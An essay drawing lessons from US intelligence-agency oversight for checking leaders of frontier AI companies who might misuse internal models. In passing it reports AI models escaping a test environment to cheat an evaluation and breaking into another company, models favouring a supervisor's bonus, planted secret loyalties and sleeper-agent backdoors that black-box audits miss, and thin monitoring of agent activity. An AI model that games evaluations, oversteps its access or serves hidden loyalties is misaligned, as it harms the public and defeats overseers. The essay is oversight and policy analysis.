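# What the history of intelligence oversight teaches about checking the leaders of AI companies

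## Secret agencies, AI companies and the problem of overseeing them

Intelligence oversight is the supervision of secret services by people outside them, such as elected politicians, judges and auditors. Democracies find it hard because the services work in secret and know far more about their own activities than anyone sent to check them. The United States has half a century of experience with committees, special courts and internal watchdogs, and much of the record is now public.

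The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI companies or labs, present a similar difficulty. They first run a new model internally, a practice called internal deployment, and customers don't see what staff ask it to do. One danger is insider misuse, in which people with legitimate access use the company's models for purposes that its stated rules or the law forbid. A chief executive who tries this has fewer people to fear than a junior engineer, who answers to managers. The record of the intelligence agencies is some of the best evidence available on whether outsiders can restrain leaders who control the secrets.

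### Who watches the agencies

Three American agencies supply most of that record. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, gathers intelligence abroad and carries out covert action. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) describes covert action as the attempt to manipulate foreign events through propaganda and through political, economic and paramilitary operations. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Presidential orders and a 1978 statute govern what it may collect, according to the NSA's *Operating Under Legal Authorities*. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Department of Justice, is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service. The president appoints its director for a ten-year term, and the Senate confirms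 the appointment.

All three answer to the president, directly or through other senior officials. Congress supervises them mainly through two intelligence committees, which the Senate set up in 1976 and the House in 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, the law requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" and to report illegal activity and significant failures. The judiciary committees oversee the FBI's police work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The FISA court rules in secret on national security surveillance, and inspectors general audit and investigate from inside the agencies. The NSA lists seven outside bodies, in addition to its own inspector general, that help keep it within the law.

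Most of this oversight system is newer than the agencies. Until the mid-1970s, Congress generally trusted them to more or less regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service. Press reports of domestic spying and the Senate's Church Committee investigation ended that practice.

### Who watches the companies

In principle, an AI company's chief executive answers to a board of directors, the directors answer to whoever elects them, and regulators enforce whatever law applies. The leading companies depart from this structure in ways that mostly favour the people at the top.

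Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, appoints and can remove four of its seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a co-founder, so he belongs to the group that controls the election of three of the directors who supervise him. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the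 trust.

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. An agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes the foundation's safety committee to halt a model's release. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe to release.

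OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but that right made almost no difference when the board used it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later and that most of the directors who had voted him out left.

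Government provides little oversight of AI companies. President Donald Trump opposes federal legislation, Congress is deadlocked, and state legislatures have focused on narrower matters such as chatbots, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The nearest thing to a national rule is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement between Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the reports. Trump praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is close to the arrangement Congress had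 with the CIA before 1975.

In December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies, chairs the task force that agreed the dates and so now also oversees the accord. The controls that Duball describes concern the behaviour of models, for instance keeping them from hacking into other systems. They do not obviously address the problem of an executive who orders a model to do something wrong.

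### The information problem

An overseer can act only on what it knows, and most of that comes from the organisation it oversees. The overseer has to learn that an activity exists before it can ask about it. Its questions then have to be specific enough that even a literal answer is informative. It also has to understand the answer and be able to check it without relying on the people who gave it.

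The agencies' history has failures at every one of these points. Some overseers preferred not to ask. In 1973 the director of the CIA tried to give Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer, a full account of its operations abroad. "No, no, my boy, don't tell me," Stennis replied, as Johnson relates. Other overseers asked and were lied to. In the 1980s, after Congress had restricted covert action in Nicaragua, White House staff set up a secret, privately financed organisation to continue it. Leaders of the intelligence committees heard rumours of the organisation and asked the staff about it in person. The staff denied that it existed, and the committees had no independent means of checking. The truth came out in 1986 through a newspaper in the Middle East.

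Overseers can also struggle to understand the answers they get. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, found that only two of the 535 members of one recent Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency. On the armed services committees, a third or more of the members typically have military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, described members spending half of their eight-year term learning the basics. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most legislators never see the secret annex that holds the substance of the yearly intelligence bill, so only a small group of members and staff can ask the questions.

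An oversight body can have a legal right to see secrets and still be denied the ones that matter. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared legislative oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one of them could lawfully receive notice that the state had authorised an autonomous cyber weapon. The statutes that give these bodies access to classified material often exclude particular operations still under way.

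Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Some assume that experts will use their knowledge to mislead the legislators who rely on them, and conclude that delegating a task amounts to giving it up. Others assume that oversight is enough to curb the problem. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Learning from Oversight* that both views rest on assumptions.

In an AI company, knowledge of a danger starts even further from the overseer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the technical teams working with a new model are the first to learn of its dangers. That information must then pass through managers before it reaches a director, let alone an official. In 2026 an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Duball, citing a New York Times report based on company emails, writes that staff had raised concerns about the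 security of OpenAI's models months earlier, without result. The public learned of these warnings from a newspaper, as it had learned of the Nicaraguan operation.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers have two basic ways of finding things out, which McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named police patrols and fire alarms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In a police patrol, according to the definition Johnson quotes, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities "at its own initiative" to detect violations and to discourage them by being seen to look. A tax office that examines every fiftieth return is patrolling. With fire alarms, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, accuse an agency of breaking the rules and seek a remedy, and legislators respond to the complaints that arrive. A food regulator that waits for reports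 of illness is relying on fire alarms.

Patrols take time and money even when they find nothing. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators therefore rationally prefer alarms, and that a Congress that seems idle may be overseeing quite well by waiting for them. This is plausible for farm subsidies, because a farmer whose payment is late will complain and has an association to help. But a person whose telephone the NSA taps does not know it, and so cannot complain.

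Zegart found other reasons why Congress hears few alarms about intelligence. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy, and intelligence attracts weaker support than foreign policy as a whole. Even the contractors who build spy satellites cannot lobby openly, as the makers of fighter aircraft do, because their work is secret. Congress did not make up for the lack of alarms with its own patrols. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, while the foreign affairs committee held 104. Zegart grants that such counts miss informal phone calls and the restraint of officials who fear a future hearing. Still, according to a review in Lawfare, Zegart's later book flatly rejects applying the hopeful account of congressional oversight to intelligence.

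AI companies get far more public attention than spy agencies do. Communities across the United States have organised against data centres, for example, and customers can report faults in public chatbots. But outsiders cannot see what a chief executive asks an internal model to do. Only employees are in a position to report that kind of misuse, and they would have to report their own employer.

Malik and colleagues propose combining notification with questioning for autonomous weapons. The state would have to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising one, and the committee could then question, in closed session, the people who had reviewed the decision. The committee would have a duty to respond to each dated notice instead of an open-ended duty to investigate. They reason that false testimony is harder to sustain through repeated questioning than a false written summary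 is to produce. They know of no direct test of this among bodies that oversee secret work, and the scheme still depends on somebody sending the notice.

### The argument from analogy, and where it strains

The argument for learning from intelligence agencies is that frontier AI companies resemble them. Both operate in secret, have technical expertise, say they must act quickly to counter a rival, and hold tools that their leaders could turn on the public. If so, the measures that restrained the agencies, or failed to, should work about as well on the companies.

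An argument like this is only as strong as the connection between the shared traits and the result. Secrecy and expertise create the information problem, overseers tolerate it because of urgency, and the amount of harm that follows depends on the tools. A difference between an agency and a company matters if it interferes with one of those steps.

Criminal law protects many of an intelligence agency's secrets, and a legislator who learns one usually cannot repeat it. A company keeps secrets for commercial reasons and may disclose them whenever it likes. No one needs a security clearance to read a company's records, so companies ought to be easier to open up than agencies, but they have no obligation to show those records. "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed," the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, because companies need not make much public.

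Unlike an AI company, an intelligence agency also has a legal mandate to spy, which makes abuse harder to recognise. An NSA analyst who reads a stranger's messages may simply be doing the job, and unlawful interception can look much like lawful interception. No legitimate part of an AI company's business requires its chief executive to spy on critics, so anyone who discovers such spying will recognise it as wrong. But an agency's mandate comes with written limits that an overseer can measure its conduct against. An AI company's overseer often has only the company's own policies, which the company can rewrite.

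An overseer of AI companies can hire the expertise that the congressional committees lacked, even though Trump said of the companies' models that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". People learn intelligence work almost entirely inside the agencies, while many people at universities and rival firms understand AI. The company may still refuse to let those people in.

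The argument from urgency once made for the CIA is now made for AI companies in almost the same form. In Johnson's account, fear of another Pearl Harbor persuaded Congress after 1947 to defer to the CIA, leaving it alone and accepting its judgement instead of testing it. At the signing of the accord, Trump described a race with China that has a winner, a loser and no second place. The companies also point to commercial rivals. Anthropic's prospectus, on Mowshowitz's reading, commits it to no slowdown of its own unless the rest of the industry joins in. Companies do sometimes hold back, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. But OpenAI's own management made that decision, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if an outsider asked for a halt and management disagreed.

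The last premise, about tools, has stronger support for the agencies than for the companies. Investigators in the 1970s found intelligence files on more than a million American citizens, which shows what the agencies could do. The argument about the companies rests more on what their models make possible. Hastings-Woodhouse lists misuse by a model's own developers among the dangers that can arise during internal deployment, before the public has seen the model.

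Companies also have owners and competitors, which agencies do not. Owners could in principle check a company's leaders as voters check a government's. But Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and a threat to withhold money would carry little force because, by Mowshowitz's figures, the company still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Congress, by contrast, controls the agencies' budgets. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Trump's prediction that the companies would be "policing each other". A rival can test a product on sale and publish its flaws, but it cannot see internal deployment, and the existence of rivals makes a company's plea of urgency more persuasive.

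Staff at AI companies can leave for rivals, whereas an intelligence officer has few other places to practise the same trade. This is probably the most promising difference, because a company that loses its best researchers falls behind, and employees who know they can find work elsewhere have less to fear from speaking up. But staff can also use this power to protect leaders they like. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used it to bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

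AI companies are harder to check than the NSA because the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, binds the agency but not private firms. A company that searched its users' conversations for a critic might break its privacy policy or a consumer law, but it would not need a warrant, so no judge would hear of the plan beforehand. But citizens can sue a company without facing the state's claims of secrecy and immunity, and the Hugging Face break-in has already led to a class action against OpenAI.

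These differences don't remove the information problem, which arises wherever insiders control what outsiders learn, but they do affect how well particular remedies are likely to work. For example, AI company employees are free to change jobs, which helps whistleblowers, but the companies don't need warrants, so a court would have nothing to approve. Each remedy therefore has to be compared separately.

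### Five questions for any overseer

Five questions bring out how much a given check is worth:

1. Who can start it?
2. What does the overseer see without permission?
3. Who can remove the overseer?
4. What can the overseer stop?
5. Who hears the findings?

Suppose the chief executive of a bank, Ms Hall, has been approving loans to a property firm that her brother secretly owns. The bank has an outside auditor.

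The law requires an audit every year, so nobody at the bank has to decide that one is needed. If Hall had to request the audit, there wouldn't be one. The auditor can open the loan ledger and choose which files to read. If Hall's staff chose them, they would leave out the brother's. The auditor could still miss that file, because the audit covers only a sample and the ledger names the firm but not its owner.

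A committee of the board hires and dismisses the auditor, which protects the auditor from Hall as long as the committee is independent of her. If she chose its members, she can dismiss the auditor through them. The auditor cannot cancel a loan. It can refuse to approve the accounts, and a bank without approved accounts soon has trouble with its lenders, but by then the brother has the money. The committee receives the full report, and the bank's shareholders and the banking regulator see the published opinion.

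If the only change were that the report went to Hall alone, the compulsory audit, the open ledger and the independent committee would achieve nothing, because Hall already knew about the loans. If the report also went to the regulator, the auditor's inability to cancel a loan would matter much less, since the regulator can order the bank to stop lending to the brother's firm.

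## How people inside an AI company could misuse its models

Insider misuse would include a chief executive breaking the company's privacy policy by having a model search customers' conversations for criticism, or an engineer using an internal model to break into a former partner's email.

A foreign hacker who steals a model has no legitimate access, so the theft isn't insider misuse. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "insider threats", which also covers employees who steal a model or sabotage it. An engineer who forgets to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet is careless, but this isn't misuse because nobody intends the harm.

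Models can also do harm on their own. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats such a model as a kind of insider, because it pursues a goal the organisation did not intend. The comparison may help security teams, but the two risks need different remedies, because the perfect obedience that would stop a model from acting on its own is also what a chief executive bent on misuse wants.

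Defining misuse as breaking company rules works poorly for leaders, because a chief executive may be able to rewrite a rule that an engineer would have to break. The law doesn't fully solve this problem. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) know of no case that tests whether the main American computer-crime statute covers employees who corrupt a model through access they were entitled to. They also explain that executives face weaker constraints than other insiders because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. Junior researchers, however, have the advantage of handling the training data and models directly and attracting less attention.

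### Three ways AI could free a leader from other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the most extreme form of misuse, a seizure of state power, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They identified three risk factors: an AI workforce loyal to institutional leaders, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. The same factors would help with smaller abuses, such as a chief executive misusing the models to defeat a bill that would regulate the company.

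Cole wants to know what the bill's sponsors have told the company's chatbot. Today he would have to ask engineers to fetch the conversations and analysts to read them, and any of them might refuse or call a reporter. If AI agents that followed his instructions did those jobs, he would not need to persuade anyone. As Forethought points out, even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and these people's reluctance to carry out unethical orders has limited what rulers can do.

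A company could end up with a loyal AI workforce without anyone plotting to create one. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but management says these would harm productivity. The finished system then follows instructions that are legal but unethical.

Some models already favor a boss slightly without being asked. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) gave eight models an investment decision at a fictional company whose chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. The instructions differed in two sentences, which told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the company was about to miss the target, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1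 percentage points for investments that would reduce short-term income, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor.

Chance could explain the gap between those figures, although a comparison with the board and auditor groups combined gives stronger evidence of an effect. In a follow-up with four models, the response was about three times as large when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor as when it went to another executive. Three of the original eight models showed no significant effect, and all eight are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Nothing the models recommended was illegal, so the experiment shows a mild bias towards a supervisor's interests but not a willingness to help with a crime.

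Cole could also work through the company's customers by giving its model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve a particular person or group. If legislators' aides use the company's assistant to summarise bills, a model secretly loyal to Cole could make the argument for regulation sound a little weaker in each summary. Congressional staff use commercial models for background research, memos and bill summaries, according to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, so a small bias could reach many offices.

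Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty. Models increasingly help build their successors, so a loyalty planted in one generation could pass to the next and eventually into government or military systems. In an April 2025 report, Forethought judged that planting one in a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might notice. As AI takes over that work, fewer people will be in a position to notice.

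Researchers have trained models with simple hidden behaviours. Dillingham and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models, trained in 2024, that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with a narrow secret loyalty. Auditors who could only question the models seldom found the loyalty. In both cases, researchers planted the behaviour openly to study it. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models could not yet scheme persistently on someone's behalf across many situations, but thought this might change soon.

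Exclusive access would give Cole an advantage even if the models had no loyalties. He could use an unreleased model to work out which argument would persuade each legislator, while the bill's supporters had only a weaker public model. Forethought expects such access to become concentrated in two ways. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and each company may allow fewer people to use its strongest model. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would struggle to prevent it. Once AI can do AI research, the researchers who now need the best models for their work may lose access to them.

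Each factor makes the others easier to bring about. An openly loyal workforce could plant secret loyalties in the next models, and a leader with the best AI could hide them from auditors with weaker tools. A secretly loyal model could also perform badly for everyone except the person it is loyal to, giving that person exclusive use of its full abilities. But a coup by any of these routes would need AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty would matter most once governments and armies relied on AI. The search through the sponsors' conversations requires only access to the records and a model that will read them.

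### Why internal deployment matters

All three factors would arise inside the company, where staff can use models that the public has never seen. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not put it on general sale.

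By November the companies' own employees were arguing about the gap. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report by Mills (2026), more than two dozen sources described unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

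Some of those employees and researchers were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but it would also create the exclusive access Forethought warned about. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for its own use of models. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

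Internal models may also lack the safeguards that customers encounter. A helpful-only model is a version without the training or filters that make the public version refuse harmful requests. Testers need such models to find out the worst that a model could do. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure how much it would help people write virology protocols. But the same version would not refuse an employee who intended harm.

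*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes other differences between customers' and employees' access. Customers reach a model through a logged connection with limited permissions, while some employees can change its standing instructions, let it read private code or have it start training runs. An internal model may also have access to personal data on a scale that no customer could give it. Elon Musk, for example, wrote that xAI's Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. His stated purpose is an ordinary commercial one, but searching for critics would require much the same access.

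In 2026 both leading companies acknowledged running models without their usual protections. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. No leader was misusing the models in these incidents, but they show that companies do switch safeguards off for internal work. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and disclosed it before the public knew that OpenAI's models had carried it out, but people whose conversations Cole had searched would not have noticed anything.

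### How much outsiders could see in late 2026

Even inside AI companies, fewer people now take part in AI research and development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" for the gradual transfer of this work to AI agents. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising and approving the results. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time.

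AI systems do most of the checking of other AI systems. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity on that platform, and published figures from OpenAI imply a similarly small share. Senior staff and committees still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

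*Handoff* is about the risk that people will lose control of the models, and it doesn't deal with misuse by leaders. Its figures matter here because every task that passes from a person to an agent removes somebody who might have objected. The monitors may be little help, because one that looks for agents departing from their instructions isn't designed to flag an agent that is carrying out an executive's instructions. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that anyone worried about coups should pay particular attention to how companies use their computing power in apparently legitimate projects.

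Companies choose what to publish about this, and each uses its own measures. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. The assessors also planned to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to report on those risks, normally every three months. But Kwon and Casper found that the authorities receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. These duties concern catastrophic risk, so they probably would not cover a chief executive who used a model to spy on a few critics.

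Researchers have drawn up fuller lists of what companies should report. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report which internal uses they prohibit, how many employees have access and how senior those employees are. Delaney and colleagues would have companies send regulators a confidential account of their defences against insiders, including staff vetting, access controls and logs. Delaney's group acknowledges that this goes beyond current practice. Both proposals would make misuse by ordinary employees easier to spot, but they would do less to expose misuse by a chief executive, because the people who compile the report work for that executive.

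### Incidents so far

The closest public precedent involves Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, it began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, the standing instructions Grok receives along with each user's question. The company said the change broke its internal policies and that someone had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

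xAI promised further checks and published Grok's prompts. It did not say what had happened to those responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). In July, American lawmakers were still asking what checks the company had actually introduced, in a letter published as Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

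If xAI's account is right, an insider broke company rules by changing a publicly available model to make it push a political message. This falls well short of a secret loyalty, because users noticed the crude change almost at once and it altered Grok's instructions, which a company can quickly restore, rather than its training. There is no public evidence that a leader ordered it. But outsiders had to rely on xAI's investigation of itself, and a subtler change might have lasted much longer.

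A leader can also shape a model openly. Davidson told AXRP that Musk was altering Grok's prompts "in a totally shameless way" to promote political views he liked. If that is right, it may not count as insider misuse, since the head of a private company can usually decide what its product says. But it suggests that leaders will be tempted to use their models for influence, which is one of the assumptions behind the more serious fears.

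Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that people in his own position need watching. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his January 2026 essay placed AI companies in the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He pointed to their data centres, their expertise and their daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and warned that a company could use its products to "brainwash" those users. The following month, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident". Amodei had no obvious commercial reason to raise the subject, but a chief executive's warning does not give outsiders a way to check what that executive does.

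### Is the danger overstated?

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued that news of a plot would spread because employees move between companies and talk. Davidson agreed that a company which asked its whole staff to keep a coup secret would fail, but he argued that a leader may not need the staff for much longer. The figures in *Handoff* support him on routine work, but less so on major decisions, which people still make.

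A plotter would also have to worry about being discovered later. Copies of a model and records of its training may survive for years, and somebody could examine them with better methods. Davidson accepts that this might deter leaders until quite late in AI's development. Filan added that anyone who managed to build a model with hidden goals should fear that it was hiding goals from them too, and that the heads of AI companies have comfortable lives to lose. Davidson conceded that this fear would make them hesitate, but replied that a company might have good evidence that its model was loyal, and that companies already release models despite some doubt about their loyalty.

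Companies depend on governments for contracts and permissions, and an army would not give a chatbot control of its weapons without precautions. Davidson expects armed forces to use many specialised systems and check them for hidden flaws, and he thinks a company might be unable to gain control of them all. The checks could still fail if one company were far ahead, because others might lack the expertise to examine its models.

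Competition would reduce the danger of exclusive access, because rivals with comparable models could give the company's opponents similar tools. Davidson thinks that even two independent companies would remove much of the danger if governments bought from both and had each company's AI check the other's. But somebody would have to arrange those checks, and the number of leading companies may fall.

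Criminal law is some deterrent, and Banerjee and Aarne rate attacks by insiders as only "moderately likely", less likely than attacks by hostile states. They also cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as evidence of what leaders do when they hold power without accountability. All three companies operated under laws against fraud and employed people who could have reported it. However, all three frauds eventually came to light, and none involved an attempt to take over a country.

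Sceptics can also point out that established democracies rarely suffer coups. Davidson argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the reasons for this may not last. He also cited Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power and gradually removed the checks on his rule. But Chávez was an elected president and took a decade or more to do this, which is quite different from a company seizing power.

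When AXRP asked Davidson for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he gave his own estimate of 10%, which he called "very made up". He reasoned that a leader would have to be willing to do something outrageous and that the plan would then have to work, and he gave each step a chance of about 40%. Those numbers multiply to 16%, and he wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president might try.

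In the same interview, Davidson called it quite likely that company leaders would use their influence over AI to gain somewhat more power. Most of the objections to the coup scenario have little force against this milder prediction. Cole doesn't need an army to read the sponsors' conversations, and he would risk much less than someone plotting a coup. So overseers have reason to prepare for ordinary abuses even if they think a coup is very unlikely.

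### Governments as misusers and as overseers

A president could also misuse AI, and in some ways more easily than a company could. A company would have to hide any loyalties it gave its models, while a president could openly ask for military systems that obey the commander-in-chief. Companies have exclusive access to their own models from the start, so the president would need their cooperation, but Davidson thinks they would be in a weak position to refuse.

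This complicates leaving oversight to the government. The only agencies now placed to test models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, according to Dillingham and colleagues. Those agencies have good reason to look for a model that favours its maker or a foreign power, but no such reason to look for one that favours the president. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the White House accord, also answers to the president.

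The government has plenty of leverage over AI companies if it wants a favour. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. Other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues argue that officials may not have to ask, because companies that want contracts and quick approvals learn to anticipate what regulators want. They cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

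They propose a technical team under Congress with legal authority to test the models that government offices use and to report its findings to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until that team exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial models, since many officials use the same ones as everybody else. Those researchers could not test a model that a company keeps for itself.

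## What the Church Committee found, and how it could find it

People who cannot watch an organisation at work can still investigate it afterwards if the law lets them demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The Church Committee, a Senate select committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho, used these powers to investigate the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Historians still treat its final report, about 3,100 pages long, as the standard account of what the agencies did to Americans during the Cold War.

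### How the inquiry began

The senators needed others to show them where to look. In March 1971, activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files they stole to newspapers. This was how the public first learned of COINTELPRO, a secret FBI programme for disrupting domestic political groups (Feinberg, Hochman and colleagues, *Unearthing and Reckoning with the Intelligence Excesses of the Cold War*, 2026).

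In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told employees to report anything the agency had done that might have broken its charter, which bars it from domestic security work. The list became known as the "Family Jewels". The CIA meant it for internal use and did not release it until 2007, but in December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported on the front page of the New York Times that the agency had spied on Americans inside the United States. The Senate voted to investigate on 27 January 1975.

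Few people in power had believed even well-founded suspicions without documents to support them. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the Church Committee, recalls in its volume on domestic spying, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), that members of his family had told him for years what the FBI was doing. He had assured them they were wrong.

### What the agencies had done

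FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and it had opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters and built an index of almost 1.5 million names from them. The letters it intercepted included one to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president. From 1967 to 1973 the CIA also collected information on the anti-war movement in Operation CHAOS, indexing some 300,000 people and keeping separate files on about 7,200 Americans.

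The NSA ran two programmes of its own. In SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies secretly gave it millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975. In MINARET, its analysts searched intercepted messages for names on a watch list that other agencies helped compile. More than 1,600 Americans and American organisations appeared on the list between 1967 and 1973.

COINTELPRO went beyond surveillance. FBI agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as government informants, which exposed them to attack. They also told the leader of a Chicago street gang in a letter that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate.

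The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King lasted from late 1963 until his death in 1968. After King's "I have a dream" speech, the bureau's domestic intelligence division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". Agents bugged his hotel rooms and tried to discredit him with churches, universities, foreign leaders and the press. They mailed him a tape of the recordings with a note, which King and his advisers understood as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

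Many of the programmes began with a narrow purpose, such as catching spies or preventing violence, and then expanded beyond it. The FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether it had communist connections. In the first year, an agent reported that it tended to avoid communist activities, and the FBI later found nothing to contradict his report. When a field office concluded that one of Martin Luther King's advisers was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters replied that there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-communist either, and ordered the investigation to continue.

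Legal doubts rarely stopped intelligence officials. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal, but they worried about its "flap potential", meaning the trouble exposure would cause. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he had never heard anybody, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful.

### Presidents and plausible deniability

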